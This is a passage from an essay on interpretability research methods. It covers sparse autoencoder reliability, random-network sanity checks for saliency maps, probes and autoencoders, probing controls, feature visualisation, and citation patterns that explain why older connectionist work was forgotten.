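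Tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, show that recovery can depend heavily on how many features a sparse autoencoder keeps for each input. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 true features in which an autoencoder that kept the 20 strongest features for each input recovered 98.4% of the true ones, while one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. In a real language model nobody knows the right number to keep, and an autoencoder with a poor setting may still reproduce the activations well.

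The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Researchers have in effect applied Blair and Pollack's test by making dictionaries larger, and the features often keep changing. A feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may become separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Elhage and colleagues had warned in 2022 that this approach makes it hard to know how many features to look for.

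General features can also develop gaps, a problem called absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". When the word appears, both are active, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary can replace the "short" direction with one halfway between the two, which describes the same activation with a strength of only 1.41. The "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short" but works for other words, so anyone using it as a detector would miss these cases.

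Making features sparser can increase absorption even as the features seem to get clearer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for a series of sparse autoencoders with the same training budget. As the average number of active features fell from 1,550 to 408, the automated interpretability score rose from 0.672 to 0.717, and the absorption score rose from 0.37 to 0.71. A researcher who chose a dictionary only by how easily its features can be described would pick one with more absorption.

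The random starting point also affects which features appear. According to Barez and colleagues, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than 50% of their features. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot, and broad groups of related features are more stable than individual features. NETtalk's hidden units had shown much the same pattern across training runs, and the problem remains even though sparse autoencoders analyze directions instead of units.

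Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would help show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Variation between seeds matters most for this use. If half the list changes with the seed, and rare features change most, a feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

### Results on practical tasks

A more modest test is whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task. They may not help when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. The autoencoder calculates the strengths z from the activation h, so z can't contain information that h lacks, and it may lose some. Using z can therefore help only by making the information easier to find, for instance when there are few labelled examples.

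In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and said it would give them lower priority. Sharkey describes this as the last straw in a growing crisis of confidence. Another 2025 study, by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with probes trained on the original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount that the features seemed to have an advantage when combined across all the tokens in a text, but that this advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could combine tokens in a comparable way. A different 2025 study favoured sparse autoencoders, but it compared them with probes that read only the last token.

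A 2026 comparison tested methods for making the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. One method calculates the difference between the average activations for different languages and adds it to the model's activations. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure, while the same method applied to sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions changed different layers of the model (20 and 25), so the sparse autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

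The way researchers edit a feature can also affect the result. If they change one strength and then put the whole reconstruction into the model, the model loses everything the dictionary failed to capture, and the measured effect includes that loss as well as the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how to avoid this by adding only the change, D(z′ − z), to the original activation, where z′ is the edited list of strengths. Reconstruction errors can be serious. Cross-layer transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders and are used to build attribution graphs. Barez and colleagues report that when these transcoders fully replaced the relevant layers of an 18-layer model, its top prediction stayed the same on only about half the prompts.

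The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Training a probe requires examples of a concept, while researchers can use a dictionary to find concepts they hadn't thought of, then check them by other means. Features can also be useful without being the model's true parts. For example, one 2026 system removes features linked to language identity from text representations, so that a search can find relevant documents in other languages. Its success depends on the search results, not on whether the original model uses those features.

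By late 2026, sparse autoencoders were a standard tool with well-documented weaknesses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks whether they beat random baselines. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat the features as one approximate way of dividing up the activations, to report how stable they are across seeds, and to use supervised methods when the concept is already known. Sharkey proposes splitting up the network's weights instead of its activations, into pieces that must add up to the original weights. The methods are not yet robust or scalable enough to show that this works in practice.

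Others are trying to make features easier to identify uniquely by training the model further, together with its sparse autoencoder. This training pushes the dictionary's directions towards right angles, which removes ambiguities like the one in the pentagon. But, as with training for tight interval bounds, the resulting features are those of the retrained model and may differ from the original's.

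## Checks on evidence that were learned more than once

A sparse autoencoder can find clear features even in an untrained language model. Researchers showed this in 2025, but untrained networks had already produced surprisingly good results in image recognition by 2009, and in work on saliency maps and sentences in 2018. Each time, part of a convincing result came from the network's design or its data rather than from anything the network had learned.

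### Random weights that nearly match trained ones

In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues tested an image-recognition network with one layer of filters, each of which looks for a small pattern at every position in the image. They left the filters random and trained only a linear classifier on their output. It averaged 53% accuracy. Training the filters as well raised accuracy to only 54.2%.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, explained this for networks in which each unit applies one filter across a region, squares the responses and adds them up. Such a unit responds most strongly to stripes of a particular width and direction, and almost as strongly when the stripes shift sideways. Both properties help the network recognise objects, and it has them before training starts.

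Training did help on small greyscale photographs, where the best trained network was right 59.5% of the time and the best one with random weights 53.2%. But many trained networks did worse than random networks of a different design. Saxe and colleagues therefore proposed using random weights to choose a design, which took 0.1 hours per design instead of 3.6 on one dataset, and 1 hour instead of 28.1 on another. They also suggested reporting the random-weight score, so that readers can see how much of a result comes from learning.

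### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the same idea to the maps that mark which pixels matter most to a network's answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output, and redrew the map after each step. If the map explains what the network has learned, it should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network could only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct ones.

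Maps made from the plain derivative of the output with respect to each pixel passed a test that randomized the network's weights. Guided BackProp, a popular method that discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

Other methods passed or failed depending on how the maps were compared. One of them multiplies each pixel by its derivative. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's derivatives are 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.9, the map is 0, 0, 0.5, −0.9. If a random network's derivatives are −0.6, 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4, the map is 0, 0, −0.7, 0.4. The signs have flipped, but both maps show the same shape because they are blank where the image is blank. In the experiments, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been made random, although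 the correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues also explained why a random network can produce a map that looks sensible. In a network with one layer of filters, the derivative at a pixel depends on which nearby units are on. Across a plain patch of sky, the nearby units are all in the same state, so the derivative is constant. At the edge of a bird, their states differ, so the derivative changes. The map therefore traces the bird's outline even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

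The check can reject a method, but passing it proves little. A program that used the weights to generate random noise would also pass, because its output would change with the weights. Some later methods, such as the one in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), were built with the check in mind, which is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Randomising the weights takes less compute than the test with shuffled labels, which requires training another network. Both tests have become common in work on images. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists them as ways to evaluate explanations, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the weight test on its own method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that how much the explanations changed varied between networks, and concluded that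 researchers need to repeat the test for every combination of network and method.

Adebayo and colleagues cite the 2011 paper by Saxe and colleagues when they discuss what random networks can do, and credit the idea of shuffling labels to a 2017 study of memorisation. They allow that maps that ignore the weights may still reveal something about the network's design, but can't help anyone debug a trained network.

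### Untrained language models

Language researchers arrived at the same control by drawing on different earlier work. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers on the activations of random recurrent networks. They credit Conneau and colleagues, whose untrained networks had beaten many trained ones at several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains. They also credit reservoir computing, which deliberately leaves a network random and trains only the classifier that reads it. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this paper and a 2019 one by Wieting and Kiela for the finding that, without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

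A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network gives every word a random direction in 1,000 dimensions and adds up the directions for a 10-word sentence. The earlier calculation for superposition gives a typical noise of 0.1 in each word's reading, so a probe can list the words almost perfectly. A probe may do worse on a trained network because the network has discarded details that its task doesn't require.

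Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random models. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which tokens activated that feature.

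In the larger models, these scores were similar for trained and random networks. In a separate control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. So the scores detect some structure, but that structure doesn't have to come from training.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure in its input. If an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, Σ z_i d_i, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Σ z_i (W d_i). The directions change, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. A sparse autoencoder trained on the result could therefore be capturing real structure, which is a good defence of the autoencoder but not of the score.

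Their other measurements support this defence. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to "bank" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The problem is also less severe in some other settings. An earlier study of chess found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

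*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above. The second version did almost as well as a normal autoencoder, scoring 0.79 on reconstruction against the normal autoencoder's 0.85, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

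But the second version is less random than it seems. The activations had 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304 = 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target direction, nearly 30 times the typical value. With frozen directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to between 0.57 and 0.62. Only the test of whether a single feature could identify a concept failed to separate the two, at 0.70 for both. So the study gives strong reason to distrust that test, and weaker reason to distrust the others.

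Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues for the control, but not the 2011 paper or either of the two papers on sentences. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites Heap and colleagues but not Adebayo and colleagues, although the two papers' titles begin the same way. Most of these researchers knew the work just before their own, so the check was never entirely lost, but it had to be introduced again for each new method.

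### Measuring what training adds

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should compare every finding with what the same method finds in random networks.

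In the proposed test, a researcher runs the method on B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe reads | Model | Layers that beat the random networks |
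|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Final layers |

For sentiment, every layer had beaten random guessing easily, so the choice of baseline reversed the conclusion.

The place-name result shows why it matters which parts of the network are random. The random networks kept the trained model's token embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers improved it slightly. Because the embeddings had already learned geography during training, this comparison measures only what the later layers add. Testing whether the whole model learned geography also requires a baseline with random embeddings.

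Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. This takes little compute for a probe, but for sparse autoencoders it could mean training another 20 autoencoders, and those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours each on a high-end graphics processor. That may be one reason the control is less common for sparse autoencoders than for saliency maps. In 2025, Heap and colleagues were still calling for it to become routine.

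### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe can be more accurate on a trained network than on any random network and still mislead us about what the trained network uses. Suppose a trained layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is h₁. If h₂ encodes whether a noun is plural, a probe can read this perfectly, even though the output doesn't depend on h₂.

Another possibility is that the probe itself has learned the answer. Hewitt and Liang addressed this in 2019 with control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label. For example, "dog" might always be class 3 and "run" always class 1. The activations can't contain any general rule for these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on arbitrary labels, the first score is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. If it scores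 95% and 60%, more of the first score probably comes from information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity. Measuring it takes one extra probe for each property. But even a highly selective probe, as the one for h₂ could be, doesn't show that the network uses the property.

The probe's weights also don't show which activations contain the signal. Haufe and colleagues discussed this problem for brain imaging in 2014. If one activation is s + n, where s is the signal and n is noise, and another is just n, the best probe subtracts the second from the first to get s. It therefore gives both activations equally large weights, although the second contains no signal. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) cites both the 2014 paper and the one on control tasks.

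To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the property and see what happens. According to Mueller and colleagues, Giulianelli and colleagues did this in 2018 by using a probe's derivatives to modify a network's activations. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, instead removes the property. If a linear probe detects the property along a unit vector v, the researcher replaces each activation h with h − (h · v)v, which removes the component along v. The researcher repeats this for other directions if necessary, then checks whether the network's predictions get worse.

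Removing one direction can also damage another that the network uses. Suppose the network ignores v but uses u, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.8. Removing v from an activation of u leaves u − 0.8v, and the reading along u falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The predictions get worse, so v wrongly looks important. The opposite error occurs when removing a property the network does use has no effect because another part of the network takes over, as in self-repair.

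The same objection came up again with newer tools. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, takes the activations from a middle layer of a language model and multiplies them by the matrix that normally produces the final scores for each token. The result is supposed to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method requires only a matrix multiplication and no trained probe, so memorisation isn't a risk. But it can miss information that the model will use and show information that the model won't use.

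For example, suppose the stream holds two numbers, a and b, and the final score for "Paris" is a. If a = 0 and b = 2 in the middle of the model, the lens gives "Paris" a score of 0. If the next layer adds b to a, the final score is 2, so the lens missed information that was already in the stream. If instead a = 2 and a later layer subtracts it, the lens shows a prediction that never reaches the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that critics have faulted the logit lens for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation, as others had faulted earlier probes. They also say that many of the old objections to probes apply to sparse autoencoders.

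Causal tests still need an untrained control. The editing test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* checks whether copying feature strengths from "Tokyo" can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris. A program learns which of the 73,728 features to copy. Autoencoders with random directions scored up to 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for trained ones. With so many features, the program can find a combination that works even if no single feature stands for a country.

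Surveys now routinely include the warning about use. Barez and colleagues devote separate sections to control tasks, amnesic probing and methodological standards. Recent work on autoencoders has also begun to draw on the older criticism. For example, *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) cites both a 2022 review of probing and the saliency checks. But Mueller and colleagues complained in 2024 that, in practice, probing studies lacked consistent baselines and often didn't verify their causal claims.

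### The input that drives a unit hardest

Researchers can look for the input that makes a unit most active, instead of reading the unit's activations. They start with a random image, calculate the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel, and adjust the pixels to increase the activation. This is back-propagation applied to the input instead of the weights. Searching for an input that produces a chosen output is called network inversion. Pictures made this way for units inside a network are called feature visualisations.

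The small symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained in 1986 shows what can go wrong when searching for the input that maximizes a network's output. Its output is highest when the weighted total at each of its two hidden units is zero. All eight symmetrical patterns among the 64 possible patterns achieve this, so the search has eight equally good answers. If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many more. Setting the second input to 1, the third to 0.5 and the rest to 0 gives the first hidden unit a total of −3.6 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 0. The other unit's weights are nearly opposite, so its total is also close to zero. The network would therefore classify this asymmetrical input as symmetrical with high confidence.

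Researchers usually restrict the search for the input that most activates a unit, but the result then depends on the restriction. For a unit with weights of 3, 1 and −2, the best input of length 1 is (0.80, 0.27, −0.53). If each value must instead lie between 0 and 1, the best input is (1, 1, 0). The second value looks much less important than the first under the length restriction, but equally important under the range restriction.

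Jarrett and colleagues ran such a search on their random filters in 2009 and often found regular stripes. Saxe and colleagues then proved that this had to happen. The response of one of their units is a sum over all possible stripe patterns. Each term is the squared strength of a pattern in the image times its squared strength in the filter. If the total strength of the image is limited, the response is largest when all of it goes into the pattern that is strongest in the filter. The stripes can sit in any position, so many inputs produce this same maximum response.

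A completely random filter can therefore produce clean stripes, so they are no evidence that the unit has learned to detect stripes. The best input also shows only the strongest pattern in a filter, even when another is nearly as strong. If the two strongest patterns have strengths of 1 and 0.9, the unit responds 81% as strongly to the second, because its response is proportional to the square of the strength.

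This was known before feature visualisation became popular. According to Barez and colleagues, a series of visualisation studies from 2017 onwards argued that networks contain meaningful features that people can interpret, and led to the research on circuits. Adebayo and colleagues cite both Saxe and colleagues and a 2009 visualisation paper, but tested saliency maps, not feature visualisations.

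With language models, researchers usually search a large collection of text for the passages that activate a feature most. People wrote these passages, so this avoids strange inputs like the half-on symmetry pattern, but it doesn't avoid the near ties. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model described each feature from at most 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. Those passages might all concern one topic even if the feature responds almost as strongly to other topics.

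The scoring procedure provides a partial check. A second model used the description to classify 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that didn't activate it. A description that covered only the strongest cases would lose points on the weaker ones. This kind of scoring is now common for sparse autoencoders, but using equal numbers of active and inactive passages can make a description look more precise than it is. Suppose the second model correctly flags 90% of the active passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others, for a score of 92.5%. If only one passage in 1,000 activates the feature in ordinary text, then for every 1,000 passages the model will flag an average of 0.9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of the passages it flags will activate the feature.

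*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats ties between explanations as a general problem and proposes reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Sometimes a further experiment can break the tie. For example, in the earlier network with output min(1, a + b), the circuit with only a tied with the circuit with only b. Suppose both units copy an input that is either 0 or 1. If a researcher sets the input to 0 and forces b to 1, the output is 1, but the circuit with only a predicts 0. Forcing a to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only b in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units.

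No experiment can identify a single best input for a unit when several inputs activate it equally strongly. For Saxe and colleagues' units, the best inputs are the same stripes in every position. The full set shows that the position of the stripes doesn't affect the unit's response, which no single picture could show.

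## Why the older work was forgotten

Network growth does not seem to be the main reason the older methods were forgotten, though it is the most common explanation. Mueller and colleagues give it for rule extraction, and it is convincing for long lists of rules. But if size were the main cause, researchers should have forgotten the methods that scaled worst, and almost the opposite happened. The early procedure for extracting automata is unworkable for a network with 50 hidden units, yet later researchers kept citing it and found a way around the problem. The causal index, the relevance estimate in *Skeletonization* and Levey's bounds all run easily on large networks, yet later researchers seem to have forgotten the early versions of these methods.

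Network size also can't explain why the warnings disappeared, because opposing paths can cancel and a derivative can be zero at a minimum in a network of any size.

### Fashion and people

From the late 1990s, many researchers left neural networks for other methods, such as support vector machines. Some interpretability work moved too, and by 2008 Diederich was extracting rules from support vector machines.

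When a field moves to new methods, its citations tend to follow. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, counted phrases in the titles of papers that language researchers cited. The phrase "tree-adjoining grammars", which refers to a way of describing sentence structure, became less common in every period after the 1990s. "Conditional random fields", a statistical method for labelling words, became more common from 2000 and then less common after 2016.

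Older work was mostly remembered when the people who did it stayed in the field. Giles worked on extracting automata in 1992 and again in 2017, and that line of research continued throughout. The engineers at Hitachi worked on water treatment and HNC sold credit scoring, so they probably had little reason to keep publishing on interpreting networks. But staying in the field didn't always keep older work from being overlooked. Hinton worked on neural networks throughout, yet a 2017 paper he co-wrote on turning networks into trees doesn't cite TREPAN.

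Another problem with fashion as an explanation is that neural networks came back and the causal index did not. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) mentions the LSTM, a type of recurrent network from 1997 that became prominent only later, when computers were fast enough to make it practical. One likely reason the LSTM returned and the causal index didn't is that anyone who wanted to build a good language model in 2015 needed the LSTM. Someone who wanted to explain that model could work out a simple method, such as multiplying weights, faster than they could find an old one.

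### Two groups studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a more recent split between language researchers and the rest of machine learning. Language researchers began publishing detailed studies of what networks learn about grammar around 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and in 2020 the main language research conference gave interpretability its own track. Machine learning as a whole paid little attention to this work because it was still mostly about images. At one of its largest conferences in 2020, over three times as many papers referred to the leading computer vision conference as to any language conference.

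When Olah's group turned from images to language in 2021, it attracted people from outside language research and often from outside machine learning. Many came because they feared that language models could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know this community was growing, and its members may have taken those researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

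New members also learned only the field's recent history. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the language model readings in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often go back only to 2021 or 2022. A student who followed one of these guides would miss the papers from the workshop's first years and might credit activation patching to a 2022 paper.

The complaints started when the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the workshop, wrote that one paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular findings were not new, and in 2024 Tim Davidson wrote that the newcomers were rediscovering known results about the geometry of representations. The main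 language conferences had also discouraged outsiders from submitting, through a preprint policy they have since dropped.

These complaints are social media posts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected them, come from the language side. Still, the division of venues and the dates of the guides make the basic charge believable, but it applies only to work from roughly 2014 onwards. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to "as early as 2016", but Sejnowski and Rosenberg had examined how NETtalk grouped letters and sounds in 1987. Mueller and colleagues also list studies by Elman from 1989 to 1991 that interpreted networks using specially designed datasets. So the researchers who complained about short memories seem to have forgotten the connectionist work too, and the quarrel between the two communities can't be the reason.

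### Different words for the same thing

Changes in vocabulary can make work of any age hard to find. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes a search of Web of Science, a large database of research papers, in which the first paper on "interpretable" artificial intelligence or machine learning dated from 2006. For "interpretable machine learning" alone, the number of papers rose from four in 2014 to 960 in 2024. Such a search misses *Skeletonization* and most papers on rule extraction, because researchers in 1990 used other words. Partly because of these counts, the survey limited its own statistics to work since 2015.

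A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found 23 publications in 2024. That count is far too low, partly because the database doesn't list blogs and forums and many people who do this work don't use the term.

Two groups can drift apart like this within a few years. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) examines two groups that both write programs to score the output of language models. One builds reward models, whose scores are used for training, and the other builds evaluation metrics, whose scores show how good a model is. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year on each topic from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords. Fewer than 10% of the citations crossed from one topic to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models. The groups used different terms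 for the same methods and kept running into the same problems.

Keyword matching will have missed some links, since a paper about metrics needn't use that word. But Gehrmann also tested whether the separation had done any harm. A 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations in 86% of hard cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, the metric scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%. The researchers who built that benchmark had not tested any existing translation metric before concluding that hard translations called for more sophisticated methods.

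### Advice to read less

Casper argued in 2023 that safety researchers were isolated partly by choice. They worked in a few places, knew each other personally and relied on one forum, and Casper had often heard them advise junior colleagues to dive into projects and not focus much on reading. A survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote had 21 subsections on methods. Only one was about circuits, and only four covered methods on which the safety community had done a significant part of the work.

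Besides the dispute over entanglement, Casper gave the example of guessing what algorithm a network has learned. This is much like program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs from examples of what they should do, and textbooks already explained why that is so hard for large problems. Another example was a 2022 method that trains a probe to detect when a model says something false. The paper that introduced it didn't discuss earlier research on probes.

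One reader replied that "reinventing" was much too strong a word for circuit research, because it was far from obvious that explaining a network requires program synthesis. The reader added that in many sciences, solving toy problems had led to theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed that basic insights could be valuable but saw no clear trend towards competitive practical results after six years of work on circuits. Another reader objected that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable in itself, and Casper asked for the argument behind that claim.

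Activation patching is a more precise version of the older removal experiments, and people who had learned only those experiments might not have thought of it. This is a decent argument for reading less of the older work, but people who have read the old papers can also describe old problems in new ways. The case for reading less therefore has to depend on how much time the older work would have saved. Sharkey's guess that it would not have saved much supports the case a little, but nobody seems to have measured this.

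### How old the cited papers are

The share of citations going to older papers grew until about 2014, which is some evidence against the explanation that AI researchers simply don't cite old papers. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), a Google study of the references in articles published between 1990 and 2013, found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, a share 28% larger than in 1990. Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, got very similar results with different data and measures.

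Then language research changed direction. Singh and colleagues analysed 71,500 papers and found that the share of citations to work at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Authors also cited about 42% more papers in 2021 than in 2014, so for every 100 references in 2014, of which 30 were old, there were 142 in 2021, of which about 25 were old. The number of old references therefore fell by about a sixth, and the rest of the fall in their share came from the newer references that authors added.

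*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. The table gives the average age, in years, of the papers cited by preprints in some of these fields.

| Field | Preprints from 2013 | Preprints from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
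| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Nguyen and Eger found that the average age of references fell in every AI field they examined but barely changed in the rest of computer science. They see this as a natural result of rapid growth, not a bias. Submissions to the main language conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022.

A field's growth can greatly reduce the share of references that go to older work, even if nobody prefers new papers. Suppose authors pick their references at random from everything their field has published. If the total number of papers doubles every ten years, half of them are at least ten years old, and so are half of the references. If it doubles every two years, only about 3% are that old.

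Wahle and colleagues disagree that growth is the cause. They sampled a database of about 240 million papers covering 20 fields and found that many fields had begun to cite old work less. The decline from the peak was 12.8% for language processing, 5.5% for machine learning and 2.2% for the average field. To allow for growth, they divided the average age of each field's citations by the logarithm of its number of papers, and still found a decline. But the correction can itself produce a decline. If the average age stays at ten years while a field grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, the corrected figure falls by 25%. A better test would compare the ages of cited papers with the ages of all the papers available to cite.

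Whatever caused the shift, it began around 2014, too late to explain why the older work was originally forgotten. Researchers had already stopped using most of the older interpretability methods by then. Zeiler and Fergus published their pictures of AlexNet's units that year, when citations to old work were at their peak.

The shift may make recovery harder, however. Reviewers seem to reward recent references. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that papers with older references get lower ratings for the novelty of their experiments, though not for technical novelty. Those experiments may really be less novel, but an author who notices the pattern has a reason to leave old work out. Singh and colleagues also found that, among language papers published since 2000, the most cited ones, which students are most likely to read and copy, drew on work from the narrowest range of years.

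Industry funding may add to this. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers cite newer work than unfunded ones. Their data don't include NeurIPS, where *Skeletonization*, *Optimal Brain Damage* and TREPAN all appeared, so the finding is only indirect evidence about interpretability.

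Average citation age also doesn't show which old work gets cited. Wahle and colleagues found that the mathematics and linguistics papers cited by natural language processing researchers are 13 years old on average, but that these researchers rarely cite computer science from more than 30 years ago. "Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, fits this pattern, since it seems to have drawn on the mathematics of compressed sensing and not on the 1986 chapter about distributed representations.

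Language models might change these habits, since they choose older references than human authors do. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found a difference of up to about three years, largest for citations that drew a contrast. But the models also favoured papers that were already famous. The papers DeepSeek chose to support a claim had nearly five times as many citations as the ones human authors chose. A tool that selects papers this way will produce older reference lists but won't find an obscure patent.

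### Repeated, absorbed and late discoveries

Some repetition would happen even if nobody forgot anything. Sociologists use the term "multiple discovery" for cases where several people reach the same result independently, as happened with back-propagation. Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science. Many interpretability methods are even easier to discover independently, because they take only a matrix product or a first derivative.

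When older work is forgotten, the main loss is its warnings about problems with a formula, since the formula is easy to work out again. Someone who does so doesn't get the results of earlier experiments with it. For example, Syed and colleagues had to deal with a vanishing derivative in 2023, 34 years after Mozer and Smolensky had explained how to avoid one.

A result can also become so familiar that people use it without citing anyone, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Few people who train a network today cite the 1986 paper on back-propagation, but they have not forgotten the method.

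*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* suggests that much of the field's past survives this way. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism. These include the ideas that networks represent things and that simple representations combine into more abstract ones. When researchers look for the inputs that activate a unit most, they repeat what Hubel and Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. Switching off a unit resembles cooling or burning part of a brain.

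A reader with a background in neuroscience doubted that interpretability inherited all of this. Nearly every science turns things up or down to see what happens, the reader argued, so researchers would surely have tried ablation without help from neuroscience. The reader found the use of dimensionality reduction to search for cycles in activations a more convincing parallel. Another reader asked why the account left out research on explainable AI, which had already discussed many of the same failures. Sharkey accepts that the choice of predecessors is partly subjective.

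Sharkey and Casper can both be right, because researchers can learn concepts from teachers and common vocabulary without reading the papers behind them. Warnings seem less likely to be passed on this way, such as the neuroscientists' finding that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

Some papers get little attention for decades and then become important. Researchers who study citations call them sleeping beauties, and the LSTM paper is a mild example. Attention can shift a great deal even among papers that people do cite. Wahle and colleagues ranked papers from the 1980s by their citations in the 1990s and again by their citations in the 2000s. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.04, so a paper's rank in one decade did not predict its rank in the next. A paper that nobody cites now may therefore still become useful, and researchers haven't necessarily judged it useless.

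### Which explanation fits which case

| Older work | What happened to it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long lists of extracted rules | Researchers stopped using them | Networks became too large |
| Causal index | It survived in a few applied fields | Hitachi published it in patents, and it is easy to work out again |
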